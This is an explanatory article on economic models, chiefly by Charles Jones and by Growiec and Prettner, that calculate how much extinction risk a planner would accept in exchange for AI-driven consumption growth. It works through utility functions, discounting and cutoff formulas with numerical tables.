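# Economic models that weigh AI-driven consumption growth against extinction risk

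## The choice the models describe and the terms they use

Since 2023 economists have built formal models to work out whether, when and how far a society should adopt an artificial intelligence (AI) that would make people far richer but might kill everyone. In the founding paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles I. Jones supposes that AI takes over much of the work of research and raises the growth of consumption per person from about 2 percent a year, the American average of the past 150 years, to something like 10 percent. Over forty years, growth at 10 percent multiplies consumption about 55 times, while growth at 2 percent slightly more than doubles it. The same AI also brings some probability of human extinction.

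Jones conjectures that the world in which AI transforms living standards is probably also the one in which it is most likely to threaten survival. If so, a society that turns down the risk also turns down the growth, which makes the choice hard.

A formal model of the choice has to specify what happens without AI (the no-AI baseline), what AI adds, how dangerous it is, how to score the resulting futures, and how the decision-maker picks between them. People keep getting richer in the baseline. Jones assumes consumption grows 2 percent a year in the baseline of his second model. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use 1.75 percent in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title borrows a slang term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. At those rates consumption doubles every 35 to 40 years without AI, so the benefit of AI is only what it adds to that growth.

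The benefit can take several forms. A level jump raises consumption once, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth acceleration raises the growth rate permanently. In a singularity, as these models use the word, consumption becomes infinite, either immediately or at a finite date. The danger takes two main forms. A one-off risk, written δ, is a probability of extinction that applies once, at the moment of adoption. An annual hazard, written h, is the chance of extinction in each year, given survival so far. Jones uses δ for both, in different models.

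The models also differ in the choice society faces. In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run the AI, and in his second, it chooses whether to adopt the AI at all. For a yes-or-no choice, the main output is the maximum acceptable risk, δ*, which is the one-off extinction probability at which adopting and not adopting are equally good.

Jones's work on technologies that kill people dates back to a 2016 paper. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled an extinction risk that rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Jones lectured on his AI work on 26 May 2023, and the summary by Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series at Princeton, already includes both of his models. He circulated a draft in September 2023, the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the working paper that November, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version,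 *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in December 2024. In March 2025, Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, and Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, released a paper in which extinction can occur some time after AI is adopted. They revised it in April 2026, and Growiec lists it as published in *Economic Modelling* (2026).

None of this work estimates how dangerous AI is. Jones uses annual extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the trade-off and calls them "completely made up". He does not say whether AI should be shut down, and in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he repeats that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Growiec and Prettner also decline to forecast the probability of doom, but they conclude that the world spends far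 too little on making AI safe.

### The planner, expected utility and discounting

The decision-maker in these models is a planner, an imagined person who chooses for the whole of society to maximize its expected welfare. Economists use the planner to work out which choice would be best, leaving aside who will actually make it. Growiec and Prettner expect the real decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose public record suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk and who may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Jones makes a similar point about entrepreneurs in the SIEPR article. If they are right, the planner's choice could be far more cautious than the real one.

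Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person. To compare gambles, the planner uses expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose that adoption leads to extinction with probability δ and otherwise to a rich future whose welfare is W_AI. If extinction scores zero, the expected welfare of adopting is

(1 − δ) × W_AI

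and the planner adopts when this exceeds the welfare of the no-AI baseline.

Under this arithmetic, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike, and that a planner who shared their instinct might accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner support this instinct by arguing that families and populations can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction.

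Welfare also has to combine years. Economists give later years less weight by discounting, that is, by scaling future utility down at a fixed percentage a year. Per person alive at the start, welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−rt) u(c_t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity,

where c_t is consumption per person in year t, u is utility and r is the effective discount rate. In Jones's second model r has three ingredients. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which the planner discounts utility merely because it comes later. The birth rate, b, reduces r, since births mean more people to enjoy the later years, and the death rate, m, raises it for the opposite reason. Hence r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years, so r is 2 percent.

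At a discount rate r of 2 percent a year, a year of life 50 years from now has 37 percent of the weight of a year today, and one 100 years from now has 14 percent. The weights of all future years add up to 1/r, so an endless future at constant utility is worth 50 present years. Extinction is therefore a finite loss, which higher consumption might in principle outweigh. Without discounting, the total has no finite limit. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2 percent to 5 percent, under which the same future is worth between 500 and 20 present years.

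Part of that range reflects a dispute in ethics. A planner who adds up everyone's utility (the Benthamite view) gives more weight to a future with more people in it, while one who looks only at average utility (the Millian view) does not. If the population grows at a constant rate n, the two views differ only in the discount rate, which is ρ − n for the first and ρ for the second, so the same calculations can be used for both.

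### Utility, death and the ceiling

Jones and Growiec and Prettner both use a standard family of utility functions, those with constant relative risk aversion. In Jones's version,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1,

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1,

where log is the natural logarithm and ū is a constant. Consumption is easiest to handle in multiples of today's American average, so that c = 1 today.

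The risk aversion parameter γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At consumption level c, the utility of one more unit is c^(−γ). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. This is called constant relative risk aversion because a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their consumption is the same whether they are poor or rich.

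The constant ū matters here because one of the outcomes is death, and the dead do not receive ū. In most economic problems, everyone is alive under every option, so adding the same number to each changes nothing. Jones sets the utility of death at zero. This reference point is arbitrary, but once it is set, the utility of being alive must be above zero or the planner will prefer extinction. With γ = 2 and no constant, utility would be −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. With γ = 1 and no constant, the average American today would have a utility of log 1 = 0, the same as if dead. A sufficiently large positive ū fixes both problems.

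When γ is above 1, the constant ū is also the upper limit on utility per year. The term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is then negative and approaches zero as consumption rises, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Economists call this bounded utility. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, though in the logarithmic case (γ = 1) reaching high utility takes a great deal of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the point where a person has just enough to survive. They measure consumption in multiples of this subsistence minimum and write utility as (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ). This is Jones's function with ū fixed at 1/(γ−1), which is again the upper limit on utility when γ is above 1. They try γ at 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2 and prefer values above 1, where most estimates from individual behaviour lie.

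That evidence is weaker for this purpose than it looks. One parameter in these functions describes both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should bear, and Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows how closely the two are related. They keep the parameter's lower values partly to represent a world in which people with little fear of risk make the decision.

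### The value of a year of life

To put numbers on ū, Jones uses what people and governments already pay to avoid death. He defines the value of a year of life as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing the utility of a year of life by the utility of an extra dollar gives the worth of the year in dollars. Dividing again by c expresses it in years of that person's consumption.

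The estimate of v comes from the value of a statistical life, the price put on small changes in the risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reports that American policymakers use a figure of about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000. In the earlier paper, Jones applies the $10 million to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, so each year is worth about $250,000. That is a little over 6 times consumption per person, which is around $40,000, and he rounds the ratio to v = 6.

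This calibration is rough. Jones divides by 40 without discounting the later years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, 40 years of life are worth only 27.5 present years, and v would be about 9. The calibration also uses the price of small risks to individuals as a proxy for the price of a large risk to everybody, for which no market or agency has a figure. Still, Jones's results are based on v = 6, and the worked examples in the following sections use it as their baseline, together with r = 2 percent and growth of 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it.

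The value of v determines ū. At today's consumption, c = 1, the marginal utility of consumption is 1, so utility equals v, which is 6. The constant ū is therefore 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The table gives the utility of a year of life at different levels of consumption, calculated with these constants.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.31 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
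| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With γ = 2, everything that consumption can ever add to a year of present-day American life amounts to one-sixth of what that year is already worth. With γ = 3 it is one-twelfth. Take a planner who can double consumption for ever at a 10 percent risk of extinction, in a world where consumption would otherwise stay constant. Under logarithmic utility the gamble scores 0.9 × 6.69 = 6.02 against 6 for staying put, and the planner just accepts. With γ = 2 it scores 5.85, and the planner refuses. (Discounting multiplies both sides by the same 50 years and drops out.)

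The constants also imply a level of consumption at which life is no better than death, which gives some sense of how plausible each version is. This level is about $100 a year for γ = 1, about $5,700 (one-seventh of the American average) for γ = 2, and about $11,100 for γ = 3. The last figure would imply that a great many people alive today have lives worse than death. These figures follow from the shape of the curve and the single American data point at c = 1, so they are not evidence of how poor people value their lives. They are a reason to be wary of using the function far below the income at which Jones fitted it.

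Above that income, v rises as people get richer, for any γ of 1 or more, because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. Substituting the utility function into the definition gives v(c) = 6 + log c when γ is 1 and v(c) = 7c − 1 when γ is 2. If consumption doubles from c = 1, the value of a year of life rises from 6 years' consumption to 6.7 in the first case and to 13 in the second. Jones concludes that people in poor countries, and poorer people in the United States, would be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for higher living standards. The same reasoning applies to a single society over time. In his first model, the best time to stop running the AI is when growth has raised the value of life so much that further growth is no longer worth the risk.

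## The one-shot choice and the maximum acceptable risk

In Jones's second model, a planner decides once and for all whether to adopt an AI that raises consumption growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. If the planner adopts it, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise the faster growth lasts forever. Apart from this risk, the death rate is 1 percent a year with or without AI, so faster growth is the only benefit. Jones also considers an AI that lengthens lives, which makes much larger risks acceptable.

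### Deriving the cutoff

Let U_0 be welfare without AI and U_AI welfare with AI if people survive. By the expected-utility rule, the planner in Jones's model adopts when

(1 − δ) × U_AI > U_0.

Setting the two sides equal gives the maximum acceptable risk:

δ* = 1 − U_0/U_AI.

The same condition can be written as the odds of a bet: δ*/(1 − δ*) = (U_AI − U_0)/U_0. The planner stakes the future that people would have had without AI to win the improvement AI would bring. If AI makes the future 5 percent better, the planner accepts extinction odds of up to about 5 to 100.

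Population size cancels out of this formula because U_0 and U_AI both equal welfare per person multiplied by the number of people alive at the start. A larger population increases the potential loss and the potential gain in the same proportion. Population growth makes no difference either, as long as it is the same in both futures, because the discount rate r already includes births and deaths.

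With γ = 2 the calculation is short. Utility in a year is 7 − 1/c, and consumption after t years is e^(gt), so utility in year t is 7 − e^(−gt). Adding up all future years at the discount rate r gives

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

The first term is 350 when r is 2 percent. It is the welfare people would have if they enjoyed the highest possible utility from the start. The second term is what they lose because they have to get there gradually, and faster growth makes it smaller. It is 1/0.04 = 25 when consumption grows at 2 percent and 1/0.12 = 8.3 when it grows at 10 percent. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and

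δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent.

One unit of welfare is worth one year of consumption at today's level. With consumption of $40,000 a year, each person's future is worth $13 million without AI, and AI adds about $670,000. The planner will risk losing the $13 million to gain the $670,000 only if the odds of survival are at least 19.5 to 1.

The gain from AI is small because people get rich without it too. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, welfare would be 300, and higher consumption can add at most 50. Ordinary growth already provides 25 of that, and AI provides another 16.7. The difference in annual utility is largest after about 20 years, when consumption is 7.5 times today's level with AI and 1.5 times without it. Even then, AI adds only about half a unit to a year of life that would be worth 6.3 units without it. After that, ordinary growth slowly closes the gap.

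Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) gives a very different result. The logarithm of e^(gt) is gt, so utility in year t is v + gt, which rises by the same amount every year without limit. Welfare is v/r + g/r², and the cutoff simplifies to

δ* = (g_AI − g0)/(v r + g_AI) = 0.08/0.22 = 36 percent.

Jones uses γ = 1.01 as his near-logarithmic case, which makes the cutoff slightly lower. He reports only the cutoffs, but his formula also gives the welfare totals behind them.

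| Risk aversion (γ) | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Cutoff from the formula | Cutoff Jones reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350.0 | 550.0 | 36.4% | not reported |
| 1.01 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 325.0 | 341.7 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

In the logarithmic case, about 41 percent of the benefit arrives more than a century after adoption, when each person consumes at least 22,000 times as much as an American does today, or some $880 million a year. With γ = 2, less than 3 percent arrives that late. To accept a risk of 36 percent, the planner therefore has to believe both that 10 percent growth can continue for centuries and that people this rich still gain a lot from further growth.

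Jones's cutoffs in the table come from the November 2023 working paper, and he appears to have changed the model before publishing *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Houlden's summary for effective altruists and non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), describes a version with two discount rates, one that individuals apply to their own later years and one that the planner applies to the lives of later generations. The working paper does not make this distinction. In July 2025 slides reviewing the journal article, Jones gives a cutoff of 33 percent for logarithmic utility and "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. A May 2024 SIEPR article describes him as starting from 4 percent but does not give the γ. Both the slides and the working paper show a large drop between logarithmic utility and γ = 2, but the 4.9 percent figure comes from the earlier version and could be more than twice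 the later one.

### What the one-shot choice leaves out

The formula is simple because Jones makes strong assumptions about the choice. He puts all the danger at the moment of adoption, which excludes an AI that is harmless for decades and then becomes dangerous, as well as a danger that fades as people learn to control the technology.

The planner can choose only once, so they cannot try the AI in a few industries first, switch it off after a bad sign, or wait for a safer version. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once it cannot. If the risk is below δ*, adopting now is therefore better than never adopting, but adopting in ten years could still be better than adopting now.

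The planner also learns nothing about the danger before choosing, so only the average of the planner's beliefs about δ affects expected utility. Suppose γ is 2 and the planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent. The average is 5 percent, just above the cutoff, so the planner refuses, for a welfare of 325. If a test could reveal the true risk first, the planner would adopt in the safe case and refuse in the dangerous one, for an average welfare of 333.3. The test would raise expected welfare by half as much as a perfectly safe AI would.

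Jones also assumes that society is safe if it refuses AI, but it might face other threats that AI could reduce. If AI removed a 5 percent chance of extinction from a pandemic or a war, the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. Refusal may also not prevent AI, since a rival could build it anyway. The planner would then be comparing adoption with a no-AI baseline that is no longer available.

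Finally, extinction counts as zero. The number itself is arbitrary, but using it here assumes that extinction destroys only the welfare of the people who would otherwise have lived. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, raise the possibility that it also destroys something more, such as human history and heritage, though they wonder whether the past has any value beyond the opportunities it gives to the living. If the planner adds an extra loss K for extinction, the cutoff becomes

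δ* = (U_AI − U_0)/(U_AI + K).

If K equals U_AI, the cutoff halves, to 2.4 percent with γ = 2. The model also omits outcomes in which people survive AI but live badly under it.

### A chance of losing everyone and the certainty of losing some

Jones equates a 10 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 10 percent of the population. This is right for someone who cares only about their own survival. If a planner also counts later generations, whether the two are equally bad depends on whether the population recovers from the 10 percent loss.

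Suppose 10 percent of people die tomorrow. If birth and death rates stay the same, every later generation will also be 10 percent smaller than it would have been. Total welfare is then 90 percent of what it would have been, which is also the expected welfare under a 10 percent chance of extinction. But suppose the survivors have more children, and the gap shrinks by 2 percent a year. With constant utility and a discount rate of 2 percent, the loss is only half as large. Extinction allows no recovery, so a 10 percent chance of it is twice as bad as the certain loss of 10 percent of the population.

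This does not change δ*, because U_0 already includes the later generations that extinction would prevent. But it does mean that δ* is not the share of humanity the planner would sacrifice. With γ = 2 and this rate of recovery, a planner who refuses an extinction risk above 4.9 percent would accept the certain death of almost 10 percent of the population in return for the same AI.

Evolutionary theory gives another reason people might treat the two risks differently. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, compare two populations in which each individual has the same chance S of surviving to reproduce, and each survivor has x offspring. In one, individuals survive or die independently, so a fraction S survives and the population multiplies by Sx each generation. In the other, a single draw decides whether everyone survives or dies.

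If S = 0.9 and x = 1.2, the first population grows by 8 percent a generation and is 47 times its original size after 50 generations. The second has the same average size at that point, but it has a 99.5 percent chance of being extinct and a 0.5 percent chance of being about 9,100 times its original size. If the draws continue, it is certain to die out eventually.

The disadvantage remains when the shared shocks are milder. If everyone survives in good periods and only 80 percent survive in bad ones, and the two are equally common, average survival is still 90 percent. But long-run growth is 7.3 percent a generation instead of 8, because it depends on the geometric mean of survival, which is below the ordinary average whenever survival varies. Evolution favours whatever grows fastest in the long run. Robson and Samuelson (2019) note in *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*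 that Robson had already shown that evolution may therefore select for greater aversion to risks that strike everyone together.

This may explain the instinct Jones mentions, but it does not show that a planner should follow it, because natural selection favours the growth of a lineage rather than the welfare a planner is supposed to care about. The result also depends on repeated draws, while Jones's gamble happens once. It is also too strong to apply literally to extinction. The long-run growth rate is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a planner who maximized that rate would reject even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, whatever the reward. Robson and Samuelson avoid this in their main analysis by assuming that some of the population always survives. Their work supports a cutoff below Jones's but does not indicate how far below.

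### The Paradox of Doom

Robson and Samuelson were mainly interested in impatience. They cite estimates that people discount the future by as much as 12 to 20 percent a year. Among hunter-gatherers, however, annual death rates between ages ten and sixty were only about 1 to 4 percent, and populations hardly grew. Shared risks help explain the difference because they can push discount rates above the sum of the death rate and the population growth rate.

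Growiec and Prettner apply a similar idea to extinction. In their model, each person has a constant chance m of dying each year, and humanity faces a constant annual extinction hazard h. The only reasons to discount the future are these two risks and births. They then calculate how much weight next year's utility gets, relative to this year's, from several points of view. The table shows their formulas for a constant population, with discount rates calculated for a death rate of 1 percent.

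| Whose point of view | Weight on next year's utility | Discount rate if h = 0 | Discount rate if h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − h)(1 − m) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| A genetic lineage (α = 0.5) | (1 − h)(1 − m)^(1−α) | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| A family, or the planner | 1 − h | 0% | 1.0% |

The selfish individual discounts equally for both risks, since either one ends their life. A family that values its descendants' consumption as much as its own does not need to discount for individual deaths, because descendants replace the people who die. A genetic lineage is in between, because each child replaces only half of a dead parent's genes, and α reflects that loss. An extinction hazard of 1 percent adds one percentage point to the discount rate in every row, because having children does not protect against extinction.

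People become more impatient when they believe extinction is more likely. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the planner in the table gives utility 50 years from now 95 percent of the weight of utility today. At 1 percent, the weight is 61 percent. This makes long-term projects, including preventing extinction, look less attractive. Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that the incentive to reduce the danger weakens as the danger grows. They think this paradox, along with the tendency to dismiss anything that has never happened before, helps explain why societies do so little about such risks.

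They allow one exception. If people believe that a specific measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI or certain safety research, will lower the hazard, they can approve it and become more patient at the same time. This exception is important because people propose safety measures only when they expect them to lower the hazard. The model also has no spending decision, so the step from impatience to underinvestment is an informal argument.

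Reducing extinction risk by a given amount is worth less in a more dangerous world, because the remaining danger may kill everyone anyway. This paradox holds if a given effort removes a fixed amount of risk, but it can reverse if the effort removes a fixed share. For a planner who discounts at 2 percent for other reasons and expects constant utility, the future is worth 1/(0.02 + h) present years, where h is the annual extinction hazard. Cutting the hazard by a tenth of a percentage point adds 2.4 years if it starts at 0.1 percent, but only 1.1 years if it starts at 1 percent. Halving the hazard instead adds 1.2 years at 0.1 percent and 6.7 years at 1 percent.

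In Jones's model, a lasting hazard from other causes raises the discount rate r, but the one-off risk does not, because it is over as soon as the planner adopts. An added hazard of 1 percent a year, whether or not the planner adopts, raises r from 2 to 3 percent. This raises the cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9 to 5.5 percent, because the planner has less of a future to lose. Under logarithmic utility, the cutoff falls from 36 to 29 percent, because much of the benefit would have come late.

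### The cutoffs beside estimates of the risk

To use a cutoff, the planner needs an estimate of δ. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones cites a survey, published in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues, of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. Jones uses a lower benchmark of 1 percent over the next two decades and tries values from zero to 2 percent in his simulations. His July 2025 slides include a set of higher-risk simulations that goes up to 10 percent.

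The next table gives the expected welfare of adopting the AI at three of these values. The planner adopts the AI if that welfare is higher than welfare without AI.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Without AI | Adopt, δ = 1% | Adopt, δ = 5% | Adopt, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350.0 | 544.5 | 522.5 | 495.0 |
| 2 | 325.0 | 338.3 | 324.6 | 307.5 |
| 3 | 316.7 | 319.5 | 306.6 | 290.5 |

With logarithmic utility, the planner adopts at all three risks. At 1 percent, the planner adopts regardless of γ. With γ = 2, the planner is nearly indifferent at 5 percent, the lower survey median, and 10 percent is clearly too high. If the cutoff for γ = 2 is 2 percent or less, as in Jones's slides, then 5 percent is also too high.

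A planner who gives every respondent's opinion equal weight should use the mean rather than the median, because expected welfare falls in direct proportion to δ. The mean fully reflects the answers of the few researchers who give very high probabilities. With a mean above 10 percent, the planner refuses if γ is 2 or 3. Under logarithmic utility, the planner refuses only if the mean is above 36 percent.

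However, the survey answers may not measure the same thing as δ. Existential risk is a broader term than extinction. Growiec and Prettner also use it for outcomes in which people survive but are permanently stuck in a much worse state, so a person's estimate of existential risk may be higher than their estimate of extinction risk.

According to Growiec and Prettner, people who quote a p(doom) usually mean the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. The planner needs the probability of extinction if society adopts the AI, which is higher than p(doom) if there is some chance that nobody builds it. Someone who puts AI-caused extinction this century at 5 percent, and the arrival of an AI capable of it at 70 percent, implies a δ of about 7 percent. But a p(doom) for the century also includes extinction in 2090, which would come after decades of richer life and would be a smaller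 loss to the planner than the immediate extinction in Jones's model.

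## Level jumps, faster growth and singularities as forms of the benefit

The cutoffs of 4.9 and 36 percent apply to an AI that raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year forever. Economists disagree about whether AI will raise growth that much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates ranging from a few percent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth. The formula for δ* applies to all of these cases, because only U_AI, welfare with AI if people survive, differs between them.

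### Three forms of benefit in one formula

If a level jump multiplies consumption by a factor λ, the cutoff in the baseline is

δ* = log λ / (7 + log λ) when γ = 1,

δ* = (λ − 1) / (14λ − 1) when γ = 2.

For small jumps, each 1 percent of extra consumption justifies an extinction risk of about one-seventh of 1 percent under logarithmic utility and one-thirteenth of 1 percent with γ = 2. The value of a year of life starts at 6, and the denominators 7 and 13 are its averages over the whole discounted future.

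When growth accelerates, consumption starts at the level it would have had anyway, then pulls further ahead every year. If growth later returns to its old rate, the lasting effect is a level jump. For example, twenty years of growth at 10 percent, followed by a return to 2 percent, leave consumption about five times as high as it would have been with 2 percent growth throughout.

After a singularity, utility sits at its ceiling if γ is above 1. If the singularity arrives after T years and consumption grows at the ordinary 2 percent until then, the cutoff for γ = 2 is

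δ* = e^(−0.04T) / (13 + e^(−0.04T)).

Each year of waiting makes the singularity about 4 percent less valuable. Half of that loss comes from discounting and half from ordinary growth, which narrows the gap to the ceiling.

| What AI does if people survive | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises consumption by 1 percent, once | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| Doubles consumption, once | 9.0% | 3.7% |
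| Raises consumption tenfold, once | 24.8% | 6.5% |
| 10 percent growth for 20 years, then 2 percent | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| 10 percent growth forever | 36.4% | 4.9% |
| A singularity in 20 years, 2 percent growth until then | 100% | 3.3% |
| An immediate singularity | 100% | 7.1% |

Jones reports the cutoffs for the immediate singularity and the 4.9 percent figure for permanent fast growth. The other figures come from applying his formula to the baseline.

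Under logarithmic utility, the cutoff depends heavily on which form the benefit takes, but with γ = 2 it stays between 3.3 and 7.1 percent for a doubling of consumption and all larger benefits. A planner with γ = 2 would accept slightly more risk for a doubling today than for infinite consumption in 20 years. With this utility function, the size of the benefit still matters below a doubling, which justifies almost 50 times as much risk as a 1 percent gain. The cutoffs under the two utility functions differ by a factor of less than 2 for the 1 percent gain, but by a factor of 14 for the immediate singularity.

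The duration of fast growth matters in the same way. With γ = 2, the first 20 years of 10 percent growth, and the higher consumption level that results, provide 91 percent of the welfare gain from growing at that rate forever. Under logarithmic utility, they provide only a third.

### Why infinite consumption adds so little

For an immediate singularity that leaves death rates unchanged, Jones derives a cutoff that is the product of two fractions:

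δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g0/r).

The fraction on the left is the share of the highest possible utility that people lack today. With γ = 2, the highest possible utility is 7 and a year of present-day American life has a utility of 6, so the missing share is one-seventh. The fraction on the right is the part of this shortfall that would remain under ordinary growth, averaged over the discounted future. At 2 percent growth, it is one-half. The product is one-fourteenth, or 7.1 percent. With γ = 3, the two fractions are one-thirteenth and one-third, which give 2.6 percent.

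If consumption would otherwise stay constant forever, only the left-hand fraction would remain, and the cutoffs would be 14.3 percent for γ = 2 and 7.7 percent for γ = 3. In this model, no gain in consumption could justify a higher risk for a society as rich as the United States, assuming v = 6.

With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this result unappealing and sees it as consistent with economists' usual focus on γ above 1. It holds even if the singularity is a thousand years away, because infinite utility is still infinite after discounting.

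The result depends on consumption being infinite, but Growiec and Prettner point out that output cannot physically reach infinity. If AI instead immediately raised consumption to a million times today's level and kept it there, the cutoff under logarithmic utility would fall from 100 to 65 percent. With γ = 2 it would remain 7.1 percent, because a millionfold increase already brings utility to within a millionth of a unit of the ceiling.

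Jones's near-logarithmic case, γ = 1.01, gives a cutoff of 93.4 percent for an immediate singularity. Utility in this case has a ceiling of 106, almost 18 times the utility of a year of American life today. Getting halfway from today's utility to that ceiling would take about 10^30 times today's consumption, or nearly 700 years of growth at 10 percent. The 93.4 percent cutoff is therefore almost irrelevant to any level of wealth that people could reach.

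### How large a jump is permanent fast growth worth?

A level jump and a growth acceleration are equally good for the planner if they produce the same welfare. Under logarithmic utility, an AI that raises growth from g0 to g_AI forever is worth a one-time multiplication of consumption by

λ = e^((g_AI − g0)/r).

In the baseline the exponent is 0.08/0.02 = 4, so the equivalent jump is 55-fold. (Forty years of growth at 10 percent also multiply consumption by e^4, but that is a coincidence.) With γ = 2, the equivalent jump is

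λ = (r + g_AI)/(r + g0) = 0.12/0.04 = 3.

A planner with γ = 2 is indifferent between 10 percent growth forever and an immediate rise in yearly consumption per person from $40,000 to $120,000, followed by ordinary growth. With logarithmic utility, the planner would need an immediate rise to about $2.2 million. With γ = 3, consumption would need to rise to only 1.9 times its starting level.

A tripling can be a reasonable substitute for growth that overtakes it after only 14 years, because its gains come earlier, when extra consumption is worth more. By the time the two paths cross, consumption is about four times today's level, and with γ = 2 all further growth can add only a quarter of a unit to a year of life worth 6.75.

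### Small gains and bottlenecks

Growth theorists disagree about which of these forms to expect. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe economists as far from a consensus on AI's effect on growth, and contrast Jones with Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) traces the gap between the two leading views to whether AI enters the production of knowledge at all. AI makes existing work cheaper either way, but if it enters the production of knowledge, it also speeds up the discovery of better ways to work.

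Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 paper by Acemoglu among the studies that predict a small to moderate rise in growth from narrow AI. Such studies usually model AI as automating particular tasks. The gain in output is then roughly those tasks' share of total costs multiplied by the percentage saved on them. If AI takes a quarter off the cost of tasks that make up 4 percent of total costs, output rises by about 1 percent. The benefit is a level jump because growth returns to its old rate once firms have adopted the AI.

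Survey evidence from companies so far fits this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If that were the whole benefit and it arrived at once, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 0.11 percent under logarithmic utility and up to 0.06 percent with γ = 2.

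However, O'Neill and colleagues note that the low estimates are limited to the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, while the high estimates assume an AI that can do almost any intellectual task. The two groups of estimates are therefore largely forecasts of the effects of different technologies.

A 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, summarized in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gives a more general reason to expect modest gains. Producing anything requires many tasks, some automated and the rest done by people. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another and is below 1 for complements. Tasks that are essential and hard to improve therefore hold back growth,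 however good machines become at the others.

With σ = 0.5, for example, total output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of income. If those tasks account for a third of income, output makes a level jump of 50 percent. For that gain, the planner would accept a risk of 5.5 percent under logarithmic utility and 2.5 percent with γ = 2.

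Automation can still sustain growth if it keeps spreading. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the labour available for each one. With no other source of progress, output grows in the long run at a rate equal to that fraction divided by 1 − σ. At σ = 0.5, growth of 2 percent requires automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 10 percent requires automating 5 percent. Growth accelerates in this model only if automation itself speeds up.

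Jones is working with Christopher Tonetti to measure how much automation has contributed to past growth in agriculture, car manufacturing, software and other sectors. One of their early findings is that information technology's share of American GDP has stayed between 2 and 3.2 percent since 1985, even though computers are now everywhere, because computer prices have fallen so fast. Jones reads this as evidence that σ is below 1.

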